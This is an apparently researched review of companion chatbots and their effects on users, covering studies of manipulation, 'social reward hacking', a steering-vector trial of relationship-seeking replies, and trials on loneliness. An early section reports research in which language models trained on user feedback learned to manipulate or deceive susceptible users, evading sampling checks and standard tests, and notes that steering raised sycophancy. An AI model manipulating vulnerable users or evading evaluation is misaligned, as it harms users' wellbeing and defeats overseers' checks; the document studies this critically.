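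Choosing the best of several drafts makes such clingy replies more common, without anyone having to write or ask for them. Suppose the language model writes the "stay in" kind of reply only 10% of the time. With four drafts, there is a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of getting at least one, and the app will send such a reply whenever one appears. With 16 drafts, the chance is 81%.

### Learning which users to manipulate

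In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation or deception. In the therapy setting, for example, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who gave good feedback when encouraged.

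The researchers then made only a small share of the simulated users susceptible to these tactics. Even at 2%, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users receive manipulative replies, a check of 50 random users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the behaviour either.

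Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to remove bad examples from the training data. This helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour, but not that any companion app has. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward manipulation, and real people might be annoyed by it. Companies may also combine user feedback with other signals, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. However, a companion app with months of stored memories would have much more information about who is susceptible than a model in a short simulated conversation.

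AI researchers use "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as a program in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues introduced the term "social reward hacking" for the use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that raises the system's short-term score at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. The score might reflect ratings, time spent or personal information disclosed.

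The definition recognises that the user can change, which a simple ratings problem leaves out. If a companion chatbot encourages a user to stay in every evening, she may eventually come to prefer staying in. Her high ratings would then be sincere, but the chatbot's behaviour would have partly caused them.

"Hacking" can also be a misleading word for what happens in a business. If a company wants people to return every day and trains a chatbot that gets them to do so, the chatbot has done what the company asked, but the target was bad for users. Engineers can try to fix a system that scores well without doing what was intended, but a company with the wrong target has to be willing to give up some of the engagement it was measuring.

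### Do people come back because they benefit?

Companies can reasonably argue that people generally return to things that help them, and that a business that harms its customers will lose their trust and then their money. OpenAI made part of this case in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it wrote that it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found the product useful, and did not judge success by time spent or clicks.

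Chai's results give this argument some support. The reward model that avoided replies users rejected improved retention more than the one that kept them talking, so pleasing users was better for the business than prolonging their conversations. But a chatbot can please users in the moment without helping them. Participants in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues were keener to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

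Trust may also take longer to raise revenue than a company's tests last. Suppose one version of a chatbot flatters its subscribers so well that only 5% cancel in each of the first three months, after which they tire of it and 20% cancel each month. A more honest version loses 10% every month. After one month, the flattering version has kept 95% of its subscribers and the honest one 90%. But at $7 a month, the flattering version's subscribers pay an average of about $50 each before they cancel, compared with $70 for the honest version. The companies' argument is right about the long run in this example, but a company that chose between the versions after 30 days would pick the one that earns less. A company losing $8 million a month might not be able to wait any longer.

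The argument is weakest when a companion chatbot succeeds, because the company can lose a customer by helping him. A lonely man who makes friends with the chatbot's encouragement may no longer need it and cancel his subscription. On a retention chart, he looks the same as someone who left in disgust. Dating apps have a similar problem, although their satisfied customers can bring in new ones by telling single friends how they met. Muldoon and Parke describe this conflict of interest, which a company can't remove by being patient.

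Companies could test much of this with the experiments they already run. Chai recorded how often users came back in groups of at least 10,000 new users. It could also have asked them how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends, at the start, after a month and after six months. Even if only one in ten answered, 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If the version with the best retention also had the best wellbeing, that would be good evidence for the companies' view. The surveys would have to include people who had left, or they would miss users who had recovered and users who had given up in frustration.

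A second test would be to pay regular users to stop for a month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018 and found that people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks became slightly happier on average, and afterwards used Facebook less. Their regular use was evidently not proof that Facebook made them better off. Companion users might react quite differently, especially those with few other people to talk to. A sudden break could be hard on them, so an experiment would need safeguards. It would also help to ask people beforehand how much they expected to miss the chatbot, and compare their answers with how they felt after the month.

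## A month-long experiment on liking, wanting and attachment

In spring 2025, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, while researchers varied how strongly its replies encouraged friendship. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, report the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They revised the paper in February 2026 and do not appear to have published it in a journal. They wanted to know whether people would come to want such a chatbot more while liking it less, a separation between wanting and liking that Berridge first found in rats.

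### Setting the dose

The researchers needed chatbots that differed in friendliness by measured amounts, so they used a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations instead of its written instructions.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts what comes next. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Software adds it to the model's own list at one layer:

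h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's list of numbers, v is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets the dose. Suppose each list has only three numbers, with h = (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and v = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1). A multiplier of 1 changes h to (0.6, 0.8, −0.4), and a multiplier of −0.5 changes h to (0, 1.1, −0.55). With a multiplier of 0, the model behaves as usual.

To find v, the team had language models write pairs of replies, in which one reply tried to build a relationship and the other avoided doing so. From these it made about 16,000 examples. Training then adjusted v to reduce this quantity:

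loss = −log σ(dβ[Δ(seeking) − Δ(avoiding)])

Δ is the change in the log-probability of a reply when the software adds dv to the model's list, where d is randomly +1 or −1. σ is the function that reward models use to turn a gap into a probability, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model moves from the original. The loss falls if adding the vector (d = +1) makes the relationship-seeking reply relatively more likely, or if subtracting it (d = −1) makes that reply relatively less likely, so one vector can push the model in both directions.

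Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available model, at multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector also kept the chatbot's manner stable when simulated users asked it to act more like a tool or a close friend. The chatbot's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions. That test applied the vector more strongly than the main trial did.

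The weakness of this method is that the vector changes many social cues together. Relationship-seeking behaviour here includes humour, expressed emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the multiplier increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered. The trial can therefore show the combined effect of these changes on people, but not which of them a designer should remove.

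### The two studies

The main study enrolled 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and race. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Each person stayed on one dose throughout. Half talked about emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. Separately, half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day. Combined with the different doses, these conditions made 20 groups of about 100 people each.

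Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropping out did not depend on which chatbot they had.

A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session with a chatbot and surveyed them again after a month without further contact. Within each study, the researchers assigned chatbots at random, so differences between groups are good evidence of cause and effect. They did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence.

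The table compares the relationship-seeking models (multipliers of 0.5 and 1) with the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1) in the month-long study. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Appeal faded with use |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
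| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 | No clear difference in trend |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | No clear difference in trend |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
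| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Adjusted for answers before the study |

### Less charm, more sadness

Slightly more than half of the fall in the engagement gap came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding models, perhaps once they stopped expecting small talk from them. The rest came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-seeking ones fell by 0.17. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, that is a gain of about 3.6 points and a loss of about 3.2.

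Similarly, emotional topics made the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates in the first session, but the difference was close to zero over the whole month. Participants also found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

Appeal, sadness at the end of the week and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around 0.5, and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Participants may also have disliked the strongest dose because the chatbot's claims of lived experience were less believable, much as the Korean students may have disliked a robot counsellor that described its own suffering.

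The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The rating rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Each extra unit of the multiplier added another 0.6 points a week, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

This rise is difficult to interpret because it came mostly in the last week, when no more conversations were coming. A person could be equally attached to the chatbot in the first and fourth weeks but feel sadder in the fourth because the study was ending. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid activity, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. But pay cannot explain why people with relationship-seeking models were sadder on average, because everyone received the same rate. The six-point difference is therefore stronger evidence than the upward trend.

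Participants' ratings of how understood they felt fell by an average of 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that the relationship was not maturing as a human one might, with closeness growing as excitement fades. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but people still felt much more understood by the relationship-seeking models than by the others, so those who became sad about losing them did not find them empty.

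### Saying goodbye

The researchers also looked for a behavioural sign of attachment. After all the other tasks, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left immediately.

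The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-session study. Participants were not randomly assigned to the longer study, and people who sign up for a month of daily tasks and finish them may be more inclined to end a conversation politely.

The relationship-seeking models as a whole also did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest at the moderate dose but also rose at the coldest end. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other doses. Some of these people may have hoped that it would finally be friendly. People may say goodbye out of attachment, but also out of politeness or curiosity.

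### Memory and beliefs about consciousness

Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 when the chatbot had summaries of their conversations and 33 when it did not. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on psychological health. It did move people's view of the AI three points towards "friend".

Part of the reason may be that a friendly manner can make a chatbot seem to remember its users even when it doesn't. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with relationship-seeking models rated theirs 13 points higher on seeming to remember them.

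The chatbot's manner also affected what people thought about AI in general. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI is actually conscious, has feelings or is aware of itself, although most still thought it was not.

In the single-session study, friendliness had no significant effect on these beliefs or on plans to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing people's general beliefs takes repeated conversations. But they surveyed the single-session group a month after its only conversation, and the month-long group on the last day of daily use. The effect of one session might have appeared immediately and then worn off, and the effect of a month might wear off too. Surveying the month-long group again later would have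 helped separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of having had one recently.

### No gain in emotional or social health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

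These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a small average effect over four weeks. They apply to the chatbot's manner, not to whether using one at all is good or bad for people. The friendlier models improved people's mood straight after a conversation by an average of 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank during the month.

People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session study suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm, since that group's health was almost the same as after one session (a difference of 0.01). The policy group's health was better than after one session, by 0.09. The paper's interval for that last figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

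Kirk and colleagues suggest that people could have spent the time on something better for them. Another possible explanation is that participants filled in the health questionnaires after their last conversation, when half of them had just been discussing their problems and the other half public policy. Their mood after the conversation could have affected their answers, even to questions about the past fortnight.

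### The "dependency" profile

Averages can hide large differences between people, so the researchers also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. They measured liking by combining daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by a weekly rating of sadness.

| Liking | Wanting | Paper's name for the profile | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
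| Falling | Falling | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | Decoupled satiation | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | Decoupled dependency | 23.0% |

Suppose a woman's liking for the chatbot falls from 70 to 66 over the month, while her sadness at the end of the week rises from 20 to 26. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, not its starting point, so she belongs to the dependency group even though she still likes the chatbot and is not very sad to leave it. "Dependency" is too strong a word for this pattern, which resembles what Berridge described but doesn't show that anyone had trouble stopping.

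The team expressed the added risk as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The paper's odds ratio of 1.28 is consistent with about 25.3% of people being in the dependency group with relationship-seeking models and 20.9% with relationship-avoiding ones. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one extra person in the dependency group for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one (1 / 0.044 ≈ 23). Most people in the dependency group with relationship-seeking models would therefore have been in it with relationship-avoiding ones too.

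The number fell to 11 when the comparison was between a relationship-seeking model discussing emotional topics, which is closer to what a companion app offers, and a relationship-avoiding model debating policy. This means roughly 27% of people in the first group and 18% in the second.

Both numbers are imprecise. The first comparison had about 800 people on each side, which gives a rough 95% interval of about zero to 8.5 points for the difference, so the first number could really be as low as 12 or in the hundreds. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and make one easier to find. The evidence for the combined condition is stronger (p = 0.002). In both cases, "harm" means fitting the profile, since the researchers found no matching decline in health.

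### Why first impressions mislead developers

Developers commonly train models on people's choices between replies in short, separate conversations. The trial suggests that a relationship-seeking model has its greatest advantage in such conversations.

Suppose a developer compares a relationship-seeking model with a plainer one that explains things more clearly, and users always value that clarity at six points. After one session, the relationship-seeking model's manner is worth 11 points, so it leads by five. After 20 sessions, its manner is worth only four, so it trails by two. A developer who tested only one session would choose the model that users end up liking less.

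Longer tests would fix that mistake if they measured how much people enjoyed the conversations. The relationship-seeking models were still somewhat more engaging at the end of the month, so first impressions exaggerated people's preference for them without reversing it. A company that tracked only whether people came back could keep choosing a friendlier model while its users enjoyed the conversations less and less, because returning to a chatbot is closer to wanting than to liking. The trial did not observe this directly, since the researchers paid participants to come back and did not record whether they would have opened the chatbot unprompted.

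General assistants are already becoming more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with a multiplier of 0.28.

The paper describes current models as closest to the dose with the greatest effect on people, but 0.28 is almost midway between the unmodified Llama at 0 and the peak at 0.5. The study tested only five doses, so the location of the peak is also approximate. The upward trend is better supported than the claim that models have nearly reached the peak, but the trend does not cover models released in 2026.

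### Attachment, addiction or neither

People who study chatbots often use "attachment" and "addiction" loosely, though both have strict definitions in psychology. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied those definitions to 12 studies of chatbots and robots. They found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They propose a wide spectrum of involvement instead of a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

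The month-long trial measured only some features of attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, a person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort, draws enough security from it to explore the world and feels distress when separated. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it displace other priorities or continuing it despite harm.

| Criterion | Closest evidence in the trial |
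|---|---|
| Attachment: closeness | Slightly more reliance, which included wishing to talk between sessions |
| Attachment: comfort in distress | None, because the researchers scheduled the conversations |
| Attachment: security to explore | None |
| Attachment: distress at separation | More sadness when conversations ended |
| Addiction: loss of control | None, because the researchers limited the sessions |
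| Addiction: crowding out other priorities | No detectable change in social health |
| Addiction: continuing despite harm | None, because people were paid to continue |

Kirk's group uses the word "attachment" for several of its measures but distinguishes its results from addiction. A higher dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas people resisted the most relationship-seeking model. The researchers think displacement, in which a chatbot takes time from healthier activities, may describe the risk better. A summary of a talk, Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, calls the results "addiction-like patterns". Anna Gausen works at the AI Security Institute and was describing the institute's own longitudinal research, so the phrase is an interpretation of these results, not a further finding.

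In an article from Harvard, Julian De Freitas disagrees with the review and argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs of attachment. His example of closeness comes from interviews with Replika users who kept the app beside them through the day, and users' grief after updates fits distress at separation. This is stronger evidence than the trial could provide, because the users chose their companions and kept them for a long time. But finding each sign in some users does not show that any one person has all four, and grief alone does not distinguish an attachment figure from other things people hate to lose.

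The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they do not present as exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and the technologies ranged from remote-controlled robots to modern chatbots. As Dolan reports it, the review found that these studies fall short of proof of attachment. That leaves open whether a better study would find it in some users.

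In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), the psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and the psychologist Adrienne Incze propose that psychiatrists treat intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. They argue that constant availability and the low risk of rejection could reinforce heavy use. Rising use might resemble the tolerance that drug users develop, and lost sleep and conflict at home might count as impairment.

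Their example is a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was caring for a young child who was often ill, felt distant from her husband and was under pressure to return to work. Over several months, she came to use a chatbot for emotional support for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. Her doctors treated the psychosis with antipsychotic medication, sleep, psychotherapy and less time on the chatbot, and her symptoms receded over the following weeks.

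The case shows how serious the problems around heavy use can become, but it is weak evidence of addiction. The account describes no failed attempt to cut down, and lack of sleep, stress and the developing psychosis could each have increased her use. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that they cannot establish causation and that people who are already lonely or developing psychosis may seek out chatbots.

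It is therefore plausible to describe some long-term users as attached, but calling them addicted would require evidence that they have tried to stop and could not. For an individual patient, the label matters less than how the chatbot affects their life. Treuer and Incze recommend that clinicians ask patients, without judgement, how much time they spend with a chatbot, what it means to them, whether it reduces their sleep or contact with other people, and whether they have developed unusual beliefs about it.

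## Loneliness and wellbeing: what trials and surveys find

The month-long trial by Kirk's group found that a friendlier manner brought no lasting benefit to health, but everyone in that trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people less lonely. That requires comparing chatbots with something else, and the results depend heavily on which alternative researchers choose and when they ask participants about their loneliness.

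Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. It can pass within an hour or last for years, and a chatbot could relieve short-term loneliness without affecting the long-term kind.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot called "Jessie", chatting with another worker, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Jessie was an earlier version of the chatbot in the goodbye experiments. For a fifth group, Jessie posed as a person, and the researchers analysed only the 37% of them who believed it. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

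| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, though that person was a stranger who was also paid three dollars to take part. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a question about the survey, but the results held when they included those people. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance in a group of only 37, so the study provides only weak evidence that chatting works better than watching videos.

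In a second experiment, which lasted a week, one group talked for 15 minutes a day to a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations, while a control group only filled in a daily loneliness survey. Among the 676 people who completed all seven days, the chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it. The scores after the conversations were also lower than the control group's, significantly so on four of the seven days.

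The relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had, people in the chatbot group should have started their conversations less lonely than the control group. Their average loneliness score before a conversation was 36.6, which is close to the control group's score on day two (37.1) and higher than its scores on days three and five (35.0 and 33.1). Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily questions made people feel cared for. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can bring relief repeatedly, which could be valuable in itself, but not that the relief accumulates.

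### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues then compared three chatbots to find out what produced the relief. All ran on GPT-4, and 1,381 people each talked to one of them for 15 minutes. One, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second could discuss the same topics but was formal and showed no emotion. The third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and it rose by 0.5 with the limited chatbot. Ratings of feeling heard, based on statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", averaged 71, 25 and 12 respectively. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference between Jessie and the formal assistant, and ratings of the chatbot's performance accounted for much less.

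The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference in loneliness is good evidence that Jessie's manner mattered. The role of feeling heard is less certain because people rated it at the same time as their loneliness, and someone in a better mood may report feeling both more heard and less lonely. Jessie also had a human name and appeared to be "writing", whereas the others displayed a label identifying the message as AI-generated.

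Asking people about loneliness twice within half an hour may also lead them to guess the study's purpose. In a final experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat, and those who had talked to Jessie were still 11 points less lonely than those who had used the limited chatbot. Part of that gap could come from the limited chatbot itself, because spending fifteen minutes with a program that discusses only grammar and sums may be slightly isolating.

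### A chatbot, a journal or a fellow student

According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the published version of this research adds a comparison with journaling, in which the companion relieved loneliness more. A longer trial gave a different result.

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot ...* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers instructed Sam to "listen actively and show empathy" and to be a supportive friend, while the pairs of students could write whatever they liked. Students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat, according to 404 Media.

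Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by about 9%. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, did no more for loneliness than keeping a journal, although it improved students' mood in the short term, as PsyPost describes. Sam expressed more empathy than the peers did, and people may rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, but in this trial that empathy did not make students less lonely.

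Texting a peer may have eased loneliness more than texting a chatbot because students could give support as well as receive it, as Li suggested in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. It may also have helped that the peer was a potential friend on the same campus, with friends of their own. A new student gains a lot from meeting one more person, so the advantage might be smaller for someone who is housebound and texting a stranger in another city.

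Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to see it that way.

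### Twelve thousand adults in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a working paper, reports the largest trial, which found harm. The researchers asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one conversation a day about personal matters with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. After 28 days, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often.

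*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that people still found the conversations pleasant.

The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out two pairs of opposing predictions. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words, or they might encourage rumination, which means going over the same problems without resolving them. They might also give people the confidence to see others, or take the place of seeing them. The results fit the prediction of harm in each pair.

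Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out, but he presented this as conjecture, and the trial's results do not establish that rumination was the cause. The control group had no daily task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a chatbot from that of thinking about one's problems every day for a month. Writing about those problems in a diary might have had a similar effect, which a third group assigned to keep one would have helped to test.

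A statistically significant result in a sample this large can reflect a small effect. The trial was designed on the assumption that 8,000 people would finish, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect were that small, a random person from the chatbot group would be lonelier than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The trial is strong evidence against recommending daily personal chats with AI to the general public as a cure for loneliness, but much weaker evidence that such chats seriously harm a typical person.

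### Paying people to stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, without working noticeably more or less. The break had no significant effect on their emotional state or general wellbeing. In a survey two weeks after it ended, their loneliness was still lower, by 0.16 standard deviations.

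About 84% of these people used AI most often for productivity, not company, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking an AI removes small reasons to talk to other people, such as getting a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. In the two-week group, 7.7% of written responses described turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have asked an AI, while 42% described little or no change.

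The payments complicate the comparison because people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, and might have spent the extra money on evenings out. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have made an effort to replace it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The sample probably excluded many people who are in love with a chatbot, because everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week.

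### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

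The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version had reported small differences between these groups. Voice appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage faded at high levels of use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Because the revised version doesn't report these effects as significant, they are a poor basis for design decisions. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better than using none.

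People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and showed more problematic use. This finding attracted the most attention, but it does not come from the random assignment. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month has more reason to keep talking.

OpenAI's accompanying analysis of real ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. Software searched conversations for emotional cues, and the company surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The paper's abstract gives the number of conversations analysed as just over 3 million, while The Star's *Generative AI*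 (2025) gives almost 40 million, which may count individual exchanges.

An average across all ChatGPT users would therefore show little about the few who rely on it emotionally. Neither the analysis nor the correlation in the trial can establish whether heavy use made people lonelier.

### Why lonely users do not prove that chatbots cause loneliness

A correlation between loneliness and using a chatbot for companionship can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 200 of them lonely, and has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If 40% of the lonely users and 5% of the others use it for companionship, 67% of the companionship users will be lonely, compared with 14% of the remaining users.

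| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it for companionship | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Use it for other things | 120 | 760 | 14% |

A survey would find that companionship users were almost five times as likely to be lonely as other users. This is reverse causation, because loneliness led people to use the chatbot for companionship. The survey could even hide a benefit. If the chatbot ended the loneliness of a quarter of the 80 lonely companionship users, half of the companionship group would still be lonely, a far higher share than among the other users.

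A third factor can also produce the pattern. The death of a partner, for example, may make someone lonely and lead them to download a companion app.

The most detailed survey of companion users has all of these problems. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) describes 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Nearly 93% of the donors had at least one companionship conversation.

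People whose main reason for using the app was companionship scored lower on wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The researchers found the same pattern when they classified people by their descriptions of the chatbot or by their donated chats. The wellbeing score combined six questions, including one on loneliness and one on social support. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship and disclosed more to chatbots.

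Heavier use of the app was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but not among people who used it mainly for companionship. Among people who used it mainly for other reasons, each step up in intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.30 higher. Among companionship users, that figure was 0.31 lower, or almost zero. The gap in wellbeing between the two groups therefore widened with heavier use, even though heavier companionship users were no worse off than lighter ones.

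Self-disclosure follows a different pattern. More disclosure went with clearly lower wellbeing among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30) and slightly higher wellbeing among other users (0.08). In the donated chats, highly personal conversations often concerned emotional distress, and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more distressing things to disclose, so reverse causation seems especially likely here. The differences in slope were also statistically significant only when the researchers defined companionship users by their stated main reason for using the chatbot, a group of about 130 people.

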